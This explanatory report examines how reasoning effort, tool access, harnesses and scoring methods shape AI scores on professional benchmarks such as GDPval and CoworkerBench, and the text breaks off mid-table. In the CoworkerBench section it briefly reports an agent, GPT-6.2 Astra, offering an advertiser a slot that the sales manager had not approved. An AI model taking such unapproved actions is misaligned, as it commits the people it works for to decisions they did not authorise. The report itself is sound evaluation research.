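# How reasoning time and tool access affect AI performance on professional tasks

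## What do reasoning effort, tool access and elicitation mean?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft legal memos, build financial spreadsheets, write software and answer clinical questions. Researchers measure how well a model does such work by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. The score depends on both the model and the test conditions: how much computation the model may use, whether it can search the web or run code, what software connects it to those tools, how it is prompted, how many attempts it gets and what feedback it receives while working. Together, these conditions are called the protocol. The same model can score quite differently under two protocols, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the protocol used.

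### One task, three ways of doing it

Suppose an accountant needs a memo on how much of a software company's spending qualifies for a research tax credit. The request comes with spreadsheets for payroll, contractor payments and the general ledger. The accountant wants a figure, the reasoning behind it and a workbook that supports it.

A model can answer immediately. It takes in the request and the spreadsheets as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes the memo one token at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If the memo opens with the total credit, the model has to produce that total before writing down any of the sums. It also has to rely on tax rules it learned in training, which may be out of date. As a result, the total is close to a guess, even if the memo reads well.

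A reasoning model works through a problem before it writes its answer. It does this by generating reasoning tokens, pieces of text that are usually hidden from the user. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per problem, and bills for them as output. For the tax memo, the model might use them to list the tests that a cost must pass, sort the ledger lines against those tests, and do the addition, so that it works out the total before writing the memo. It can still make mistakes when adding up four hundred payroll lines in text, though, and more reasoning won't reveal a rate that changed after its training ended.

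Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much of this working the model does before and between its actions. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though the available levels vary by model. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists levels from "low" to "max". Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so "high" does not produce the same amount of thinking in both. Using the default setting doesn't ensure a like-for-like comparison either, because some Anthropic models default to "medium" and others to "high".

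Effort is also easy to confuse with a token budget. Effort influences how much text a model tends to use, while a token budget limits how much it can read and write in one attempt. OpenAI warns that a request can hit its output limit while the model is still reasoning, so the customer pays but receives no visible answer. An evaluator who sets the limit too low will record repeated failures that look like wrong answers.

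The third way is to let the model act. Tool access is permission for the model to act outside its own text. It lets the model search for the current rate and load the spreadsheets into a short program that does the sums. If some contractors invoiced in another currency, the model might convert those amounts and run the program again. It can also open the finished workbook and fix a column that is cut off. People usually call a model that works this way an agent.

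A model with tool access still only produces text. To run a program, it writes a request in an agreed format. Software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the program, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that distributes tasks and collects grades. "Harness" on its own nearly always means the agent harness.

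Harnesses vary considerably in the tools they provide. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI systems, built a series of them for one set of experiments. The simplest offered a command line and the programming language Python, and later versions added browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. A harness also manages memory, because a long job will exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the harness replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary written by the model whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. If a summary left out the exchange rate for the contractor invoices, the tax memo could be wrong, partly because of the harness.

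The loop explains why agents use so many tokens. Unless the provider stores earlier text for reuse, the model rereads the whole conversation at every call. If the tax request and its spreadsheets take up 20,000 tokens and the model writes 2,000 more in each of ten calls, it writes 20,000 tokens in total and reads 290,000. A study's token budget may count only the tokens written or also include those read. In this example, the combined count is 310,000, more than fifteen times the number written.

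### Three ways to spend more computation

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. An evaluator can allow more of it in three ways.

One way to use more reasoning time is to make a single attempt longer. The model thinks for longer, drafts, rereads and revises, and each step can build on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues call this serial scaling. It suits work in which an early finding changes what to do next, but early mistakes also carry into later steps.

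Another approach is to run several independent attempts in parallel. In best-of-N, the model makes N attempts and a judge or a test picks the one to submit. METR's most elaborate harness applied the same idea to individual steps, generating eight possible actions each time and taking the one that a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored highest.

Some scores for parallel attempts assume that a correct answer will always be chosen if there is one. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, while the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 75% and three attempts, the chances are about 98% and 42%. An accountant who receives three such memos, cannot tell which is right and picks one at random has a 75% chance of picking a correct one. Best-of-N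 can reach the pass@k figure only if the judge recognises a correct memo whenever there is one.

The remaining option is more tool calls. These overlap with serial scaling because they also lengthen an attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues count both longer thinking and more tool calls as serial scaling. But tool calls can give the model information that it couldn't get by rearranging what it already has. A search can return a fact that the model lacked, and a program can correctly calculate a sum that the model would have got wrong.

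Feedback can make any extra computation more effective. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer repeatedly within one attempt, and told them either only that the answer had been saved or whether it was correct, which is known as oracle feedback. Scores obtained with oracle feedback reflect conditions that real users seldom have. For example, nobody can tell the accountant's model that its tax figure is wrong before the memo goes out. Programmers with a good set of tests come closest to having this kind of feedback.

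In a plain conversation without tools, a higher effort setting mostly makes the model think longer. In an agent, it also affects tool calls, because Anthropic applies the setting to every token the model generates. At low effort, Anthropic's models tend to combine several operations into one call and act without explaining a plan first. At higher effort, they may make more calls and explain a plan before acting. Anthropic also tells ordinary users that, at higher effort, Claude might try an approach, check the output and redo what failed before showing a reply. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels on the same tasks and found that agents at higher effort checked their own work more heavily and looked for an existing solution more often. Higher effort can also increase parallel work if the harness lets a model delegate parts of the job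 to "subagents". For several models, Anthropic advises a generous output limit at the top effort levels to leave room for subagents. The evaluator usually still sets the number of complete attempts in best-of-N.

Moving the tax task from low to max effort may change how long the model thinks, whether it looks up the current rate and whether it opens the finished workbook. If the memo improves, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether longer thinking caused the improvement. To separate the causes, researchers need an ablation, an experiment that changes one element, such as web search, and holds the rest fixed.

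### How the work gets a score

Evaluators score professional work in four main ways, and the choice affects which improvements show up.

In expert preference grading, someone from the occupation compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks drawn from real jobs, uses this method to compare a model's work with a human expert's. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work; some reports add ties, which can raise the figure considerably. This method can capture qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether a memo suits its reader. But it is slow and expensive, and a preference is weak evidence of whether either piece of work was good enough to use. A grader short of time may also reward a tidy spreadsheet and miss a wrong formula in it.

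A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts, that a grader uses to mark work. For the tax memo, one criterion might be "excludes contractors based abroad". For HealthBench, a medical test that McFadyen and colleagues used, physicians designed rubrics for individual conversations. Rubrics allow partial credit and show where the work fell short, but they don't penalize errors that nobody anticipated. Vague criteria lead to inconsistent marks. A second language model often marks the work, and Anthropic cautions that such graders vary from run to run and need checking against human judgment.

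Exact-answer scoring compares the result with a known value, such as the correct credit in dollars. It is inexpensive and leaves little room for the grader's personal judgment. However, it does not assess the working, so a lucky guess, a figure copied from a website and a careful calculation all get the same mark if the answer is the same. A memo with sound reasoning but one mistyped digit in the answer gets no marks, and a strict text comparison may reject a correct figure in an unexpected format.

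Automated tests run the work and check whether it behaves as required. They are common for software, where a test suite can check that a fix repairs the fault without breaking anything else. For the workbook, a test might change one salary and check that the total changes. Tests miss whatever they weren't written to check, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code. They can also reject good work. In describing an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the test looks in only one place.

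These blind spots matter for any claim about effort or tools. An agent that opens its file and repairs the layout may score higher with expert graders but no higher on an exact-answer test. Web search might correct the tax rate in a memo, and so raise its score on an exact-answer test, without making the memo more pleasant to read.

### What a gain of ten points means

Researchers usually report changes in percentage points, meaning the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, but a 25% increase on the starting score. Confusing the two can make a modest gain sound large.

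The same gain in points can also represent different amounts of improvement, because a score cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 40% to 50% has eliminated a sixth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has gained half as many points but eliminated half of its failures. A model that starts at 97% can gain at most three points, however much the extra effort helps.

The highest achievable score is often below 100%. Some tasks contain faults that no model can overcome, and when a leading model scores zero across many attempts at a task, Anthropic considers a broken task a more likely explanation than an incapable agent. Win rates also have a ceiling. If the model and the human expert both wrote faultless memos and graders could not call a tie, they would have to choose on taste, and the win rate might settle near 50%. When a test has few tasks, each one has a large effect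 on the score. McFadyen and colleagues used twelve mathematics problems, so a model that goes from never solving one of them to always solving it gains more than eight points.

### Elicitation, and the question it raises

The term elicitation is used mostly in safety testing, where the worry is that a test will understate what a model could do if misused. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, through techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several responses, and placing the model in a scaffold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also counts fine-tuning, which is additional training. For questions about effort and tools, it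 is more useful to define elicitation narrowly, as choosing the prompt, tools, budget and harness that bring out what a model can already do, without retraining it.

The elicitation gap is then the difference between the score a model got and the best score it could have reached under a better protocol. Writing S(M, P) for the score of model M under protocol P,

$$\text{gap}(M,P) = \max_{P'} S(M,P') - S(M,P)$$

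where P′ ranges over all the protocols that count as fair. Nobody can try them all, so experiments find only a lower bound on the gap. And "fair" needs deciding in advance. If P′ may include oracle feedback or a web page containing the solution, the gap will look large and have little to do with the model.

A low score can therefore have several causes. METR's guidelines for evaluators (2024) separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works across tasks, as when the harness accidentally cuts off the instructions, or the model submits without checking its work despite having plenty of budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR added a category of tradeoffs for habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of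 budget before it finishes. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into them.

A model's score can rise with effort or tools for different reasons, and the reason affects what the rise shows about the model. Suppose the tax memo fails without tools and passes with them. The model may have been able to apply the rules all along and needed only a reliable way to add, in which case the first test understated its ability. Or its search may have found a published memo on nearly identical facts, in which case the pass is weak evidence of how it would handle the next client. The reason may not matter to the accountant, provided that the same tools are always available and the next client's memo is just as good. It does matter to someone asking whether this year's model is better than last year's, because if the newer model also had a better harness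 and a larger budget, the difference in scores reflects all three changes. Answering that question requires a matched comparison, in which both models work under the same protocol.

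## What did OpenAI's GDPval experiments find?

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI models do the kind of work people do for a living. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also varied reasoning effort, gave GPT-5 a better prompt and harness, and removed information from the task descriptions. All three affected the score, with no change to the model itself.

### How the benchmark works

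The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and accountants. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own past work, and reviewers checked each task at least three times.

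A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that an expert made in response. In one example from Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to handling reservations. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and had experts grade the models' work on them. The median task in this set takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

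To score a model, OpenAI showed an expert from the relevant occupation the request, the reference files and unlabelled pieces of work by the model and by a human professional. The expert ranked the pieces of work, with ties allowed, which took over an hour on average. For the headline results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

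Experts often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured the agreement between two grades, H₁ and H₂, as

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

By this measure, agreement between experts averaged 71%. Two graders choosing win or loss at random would average 50%. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5 at high effort, whose agreement with the experts was 66%. It matched them less well on the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access.

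Averaging over many comparisons reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference most graders share. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% to 48% of comparisons on spreadsheets, PDFs and slide decks, but did much worse on plain text. The Decoder suggested that neat layout was swaying the graders. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so the pattern could have another cause.

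### Low, medium and high effort

To test the effect of reasoning effort, OpenAI ran two of its 2025 reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, at low, medium and high effort. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues report gains of up to 4.3 percentage points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. They say performance improved predictably with effort, so these are presumably the gains from low to high. On a set of 220 tasks, the gains amount to about nine tasks for o3 and thirteen for GPT-5.

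Both these gains and the difference between the two models look modest. In the paper's estimate of how much time and money models could save, GPT-5's win rate is 39.0% and o3's is 35.2%, a gap of 3.8 points. If those figures come from high effort and the effort experiment used the same measure, raising GPT-5's effort from low to high improved the win rate more than switching from o3 to GPT-5 did. A tester who ran GPT-5 at low effort and o3 at high effort might have ranked o3 first.

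It isn't clear what the models did with the extra computation, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not separate longer thinking from extra searches or file checks. The models presumably had web search and code execution, as in the headline test. Three effort levels on two models from one company are also too few to show where gains level off or whether other companies' models would respond the same way.

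### A better prompt and harness

The next experiment changed GPT-5's instructions and the software around it. Before these changes, many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. GPT-5 can take in images, so it could have looked at its pages before submitting them, but it did so in only 15% of cases.

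OpenAI wrote a prompt that made this inspection compulsory. GPT-5 had to:

- convert every document, slide deck and spreadsheet into images, one per page or slide
- look at each image for text or graphics that were cut off, overlapping, blank or hard to read
- write short programs to check for blank pages and overlaps
- compare the finished work with what the request asked for
- open every file just before submitting it, to make sure that it worked.

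If GPT-5 found a formatting fault, it had to fix it and repeat the whole routine. OpenAI told it there was no time limit. Other instructions targeted particular faults. One banned a special type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers and may have caused the black squares. Others specified which program should create PDFs, recommended fonts that work on every platform, and limited the covering message to four sentences.

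At the same time, OpenAI made two changes to the harness. It allowed GET requests from GPT-5's workspace, so programs there could fetch material from the web. It also used best-of-four sampling, with GPT-5 as the judge. The judge received the request and reference files along with the four submissions.

GPT-5 now inspected its work visually in 97% of cases. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate against human experts rose by five percentage points.

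Patwardhan and colleagues are inconsistent about which changes produced the five-point gain. In the main text, they credit prompting. In the caption to the chart showing the result, they credit both prompt tuning and scaffolding, meaning the harness. On the poster, they list additional reasoning, prompting and scaffolding together, then give the five-point gain as an example. They don't report testing the prompt and best-of-4 separately, so it is safest to attribute the gain to all the changes together, including the three extra attempts at each task. The improvement in formatting is easier to credit to the prompt, which explicitly instructed GPT-5 to look for formatting faults, but a judge choosing among four submissions would also tend to reject the one with the worst formatting.

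GPT-5 now visually inspected its work in almost every attempt, but nearly two-thirds of its slide decks still had serious errors. It either missed these errors or failed to fix them.

GPT-5 lost more often because it didn't follow instructions than because of broken formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written explanations by type of failure. They attributed a loss to a failure to follow instructions, such as leaving out required content, in about 10% of all GPT-5's submissions, and to broken formatting in about 5%. They left unclear explanations unlabelled, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, a prompt that mostly improves appearance can only reverse the losses that appearance caused.

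A company that copied this prompt might see a smaller gain than OpenAI did, because OpenAI wrote it after studying GPT-5's failures on GDPval and then measured the improvement on GDPval. The instructions are general, and Patwardhan and colleagues say they aren't tailored to any particular question, but they don't report testing the prompt on new tasks.

### Requests with less information

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on shortened versions of the requests, which averaged 42% of their original length. These left out details such as where to find certain data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded the work, and GPT-5 did worse than with the full requests. It struggled in particular to work out the missing context. OpenAI ran this experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates don't match those in the rest of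 the paper.

The result matters because GDPval's requests are unusually complete. Graders rated 89% of the requests in the public set as well specified, and the model never has to ask a question or deal with a change of plan. In an office, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. With higher reasoning effort, a model might use the files to fill in some of the details a request leaves out, but OpenAI didn't test that.

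### What the design cannot show

GDPval gives no estimate of how much tools add to a score. In the headline test, OpenAI turned on web search and code execution for all its own models, and reports no run with either switched off. The effect of web search would have been easier to isolate than that of code execution, because without code execution a model can only write text and has no direct way to produce a slide deck or an Excel file.

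GDPval's setup was a sensible way to see the best that each company offered, but it didn't compare different companies' models under matched conditions. OpenAI ran its own models through its developer interface but used the consumer apps for Claude, Gemini and Grok, which handled files more reliably. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI had chosen the Claude app partly to include Anthropic's upgraded feature for creating files, so some of Claude's lead may have come from that software.

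OpenAI asked another group of experts to rate GPT-5 submissions that had lost to human work. Their most common verdict was that the submission was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. A five-point gain in win rate could therefore include many submissions that were already good enough to use, and it could leave the rate of catastrophic failures unchanged.

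### How scores have changed since 2025

The 2025 results are now a poor guide to what models can do. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December; the figure appears to count ties. The following April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed these results, all of which count wins and ties together:

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties |
|---|---|
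| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The best score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in well under a year. Better models probably account for most of the gain, but new prompts, harnesses and effort settings may also have contributed, and the two scores alone can't show how much. More computation didn't guarantee a higher score. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions at six times the price per token of GPT-5.5, scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5.

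Some published GDPval figures leave ties out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows the plain win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

By July 2026, OpenAI had switched to GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives GDPval-AA ratings of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, but has no wins-or-ties figure for GDPval.

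### Artificial Analysis's version

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 public tasks but runs every model in the same harness, called Stirrup. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt per task and up to 250 turns, where a turn is one message from the model plus any tool calls in it. The model has tools to search the web, fetch pages, run code, view image files (if it accepts images), submit its work and give up. When it has filled more than 70% of its context window, the harness prompts it to summarise its progress and clears the earlier conversation. Claude no longer benefits from the file features in Anthropic's app, so the comparison between companies is fairer than OpenAI's was, though a common harness can still suit some models better than others.

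The grading is very different. Artificial Analysis compares models with each other, and the judges are themselves AI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of the three judges each comparison without knowing which models produced the work. Artificial Analysis then converts the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the conventional Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a comparison with probability

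$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Elo ratings only have meaning relative to the other competitors, and Artificial Analysis has changed the reference point. Version 2 anchored the scale to human professional work, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. The current version, 2.1, sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at max effort to 1600. Readers therefore can't compare OpenAI's July figures directly with current ones, or tell from a current rating how often a model would beat a human expert.

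Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first among models released up to November 2026, with a rating of 1866 at max effort. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, on 1857, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 1856, are too close to separate from it. The leaderboard also includes four Claude models at two effort levels, max and the level below it, xhigh. These pairs offer a newer version of OpenAI's effort experiment, with the tasks, tools and harness held fixed:

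| Model | Rating at xhigh | Rating at max | Difference | Implied chance that max beats xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1742 ± 22 | 1838 ± 23 | 96 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1753 ± 24 | 1830 ± 27 | 77 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1836 ± 22 | 1866 ± 26 | 30 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1741 ± 18 | 1767 ± 18 | 26 | 54% |

All four models did better at max, though the two smaller differences could be noise. Sonnet 5.5 at max matched Opus 5.5 at xhigh, so raising its effort one step helped about as much as switching models. These chances are approximations from the standard Elo formula. They estimate how often one piece of AI work would be preferred to another, so they aren't comparable with the 6.1 points that GPT-5 gained against human experts.

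Although every model runs in the same harness, the GDPval-AA ranking reflects differences in effort settings and output limits as well as differences between models. Most of the leading entries ran at max effort, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is listed at "high", and Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. Every model also has web search and code execution, so GDPval-AA can't measure what those tools contribute.

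## How much does more reasoning time raise scores?

On GDPval, GPT-5 gained about six percentage points when OpenAI raised its reasoning effort. Other researchers tested models on other kinds of professional work, changing only the effort setting or the time limit, and found effects ranging from a small loss to a gain of more than 26 points. The results vary partly because of differences in the kind of work, the scoring method and the meaning of "low" effort, which for some models is almost no reasoning.

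### Reports and spreadsheets

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 tasks from physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring the sort of multi-page report a professional might ask a junior colleague to write. In one finance task, an investment bank wants a memo on how an international vaccination fund raised money on capital markets, and whether other causes could do the same. The models worked from documents supplied with the question. Specialists wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task, and a language model marked the reports against them. The models wrote 16 reports per task, so the averages are fairly precise for these 40 tasks.

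| GPT-5's effort | Score | Standard deviation across runs | Tokens written per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 61.1% | 1.3 | 2,282 |
| Low | 62.9% | 1.9 | 4,860 |
| Medium | 65.2% | 1.8 | 9,911 |
| High | 65.9% | 1.1 | 14,583 |

GPT-5 scored 4.8 points higher at high effort than at minimal effort, using more than six times as many tokens. Nearly all of that gain came between minimal and medium effort, and the remaining 0.7 points between medium and high could be due to chance.

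GPT-5's reports got shorter with more reasoning, from about 7,300 characters at minimal effort to 5,450 at high effort. The extra tokens went into reasoning that doesn't appear in the reports. Although longer reports tend to satisfy more criteria, greater length therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's higher scores at high effort.

The gain varied widely between fields. GPT-5's score rose by 13.8 points in chemistry, 5.0 in consulting and 2.6 in finance, and fell by 2.3 in physics. Chemistry accounts for nearly three-quarters of the overall gain. Each field probably has only about ten tasks, though, so a few unusual ones could produce differences like these.

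Wang and colleagues also tested four models that can run with thinking switched on or off. Thinking added 0.3 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (The paper's text gives the largest gain as 2.3, but its results table gives 2.8.) The two smallest gains are small enough to be random variation. All these models date from 2025, so current models may gain more or less.

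A newer model gained about as little on spreadsheets. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) built MBABench-2.0, which has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch. They estimate that the hardest task would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, scored 86.9 out of 100 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max.

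A gain of 3.2 points is larger than it sounds because the scale is compressed. Many of the 129 criteria concern structure and formatting, and an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50. At max effort, Fable 5.1 recovered about a quarter of the marks it lost at low effort. The score doesn't show whether more of the workbooks became usable, since a workbook can gain marks for clearer labels while its valuation stays wrong. To pass a task outright, an agent must answer every question correctly and fail very few of the other criteria, and the best agent in the study did this on only 16% of tasks. Some of the difference between effort levels may also be luck, because Poeltl and colleagues recorded one attempt per task.

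### Tasks that a model passes or fails

Gains seem to vary more when a model has to meet a fixed standard to get any credit. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow instructions over a long context, reports strict pass rates for several models at two effort settings. Higher effort raised the pass rate by 3.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 passed 21.5% of tasks at both settings, and GLM 5.2 dropped 2.7 points. Sonnet 4.6's gain was a 35% relative increase because its pass rate was low, reaching only 10.4% at the higher setting.

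GPT-6 Sol gained far more on everyday digital work such as comparing products and planning trips. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 77 such tasks on the live web. To pass, a submission had to earn at least 85% of the available marks and avoid a low mark on any component. GPT-6 Sol passed 23 tasks (29.9%) at low effort and 35 (45.5%) at max. The size of that gain is uncertain because Huang and colleagues scored only one completed run per task. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a 95% interval from about zero to 30 percentage points. The true interval is probably narrower, because GPT-6 Sol attempted the same tasks both times.

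*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), the most informative study of office work, has more runs and more models. It places each agent in a simulated organisation for one working day, with a job, an inbox, a chat account, a calendar and a folder of background material. Other language models play the agent's colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks span 60 occupations and include 566 checks, each on one thing the agent must do or must not do. An agent solves a task only if it passes every check for that task.

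Barres and colleagues ran nine models at low effort and at a higher setting, three times per task. The higher setting was "max" for most models, "xhigh" for Grok 4.7 and "high" for Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Tasks solved, low effort | Tasks solved, higher effort | Gain in points | Reasoning tokens per run | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 47.0% | 26.3 | 751 → 42,737 | 16 → 47 |
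| GPT-6.2 Astra | 55.1% | 68.2% | 13.5 | 6 → 9,637 | 22 → 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.7% | 57.3% | 8.7 | 2,571 → 71,745 | 18 → 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.0% | 26.0% | 8.0 | 3,909 → 25,528 | 18 → 35 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 48.0% | 55.3% | 7.3 | 11,101 → 41,299 | 36 → 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.7% | 50.0% | 6.3 | 112 → 20,540 | 34 → 66 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 13.8% | 18.2% | 4.3 | 1,848 → 11,124 | 19 → 34 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 33.3% | 35.0% | 1.7 | 2,545 → 7,216 | 29 → 37 |
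| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.0% | 17.7% | 1.7 | 11,666 → 25,676 | 37 → 44 |

The gains cover only tasks with three scored runs at both settings, so they can differ slightly from the gap between the two percentages.

Only the gains for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are statistically significant once Barres and colleagues correct for testing nine models. The other seven models may also have benefited, since all nine scores rose and, with 100 tasks, a real gain of six or eight points can easily fail such a test. However, higher effort may have had almost no effect on Muse Wonder and DeepSeek.

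Opus 5.5 gained the most, partly because it reasoned so little at low effort, averaging 751 reasoning tokens over a whole simulated workday. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only six reasoning tokens at low effort, with none in most runs, yet it solved about as many tasks as Gemini 4 Carbon did with 41,299. More reasoning tends to help a given model, but across all the models and settings in the study, neither reasoning tokens nor turns correlated significantly with the share of tasks solved.

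The ranking also changed with effort. Muse Wonder beat Opus 5.5 by 13 points at low effort, but Opus 5.5 led by 12 points at max effort.

Higher effort cut failures by 30% on checks that require an action, such as telling a colleague about a change, but by only 10% on checks that forbid one. In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule has changed at short notice. GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort updated the listings and told the right departments, but in two of its three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager hadn't approved.

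The simulation may overstate the benefit of high effort because every turn takes 30 simulated seconds, no matter how long the model reasons. An agent can therefore think for several minutes in one turn without missing a deadline, though extra turns do use up the simulated day.

The effect of effort is harder to determine from published results on freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, scored mainly by the share that an agent completes to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives one rate for each model on this benchmark, including 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Center also paired the newer models with a stronger harness, so these rates don't isolate the effect of effort.

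### Engineering over hours

An effort setting only loosely controls how long a model works. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) varied the time limit directly, on engineering tasks long enough for the difference between minutes and hours to matter.

OWE-Bench has 26 tasks: eight in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. In one, the agent designs an electric aircraft, which a simulator then flies in 34 conditions the agent hasn't seen. Others involve sizing the concrete frames of buildings, teaching a small language model to solve chess puzzles, and forecasting storm surges. Time limits range from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8. Agents can search a stored copy of the web but can't download code, data or models.

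Every task starts from a working but improvable solution, and there is no pass mark. If the agent's submission earns a raw reward r, the starting solution earns b, and c is an estimate of the best attainable result, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

An agent that improves nothing gets 0%, and one that reaches the estimated ceiling gets 100%. The agent receives some cases to test its work on, but its score comes from hidden ones. On average, models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones. Scoring on hidden cases makes it hard for an agent to gain from extra time merely by tuning its solution to the visible tests.

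Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 tasks at eight time limits, starting at 1/128 of the task's full limit and doubling each time. They changed only the limit and the time stated in the instructions. If a run reached its limit, the harness stopped it and the grader scored whatever the agent had produced. Each model made four attempts per task at the shorter limits and eight at the full limit. The "equivalent" column shows how long each limit would be for a task with a full limit of eight hours.

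| Share of limit | Equivalent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 3.75 minutes | 8.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
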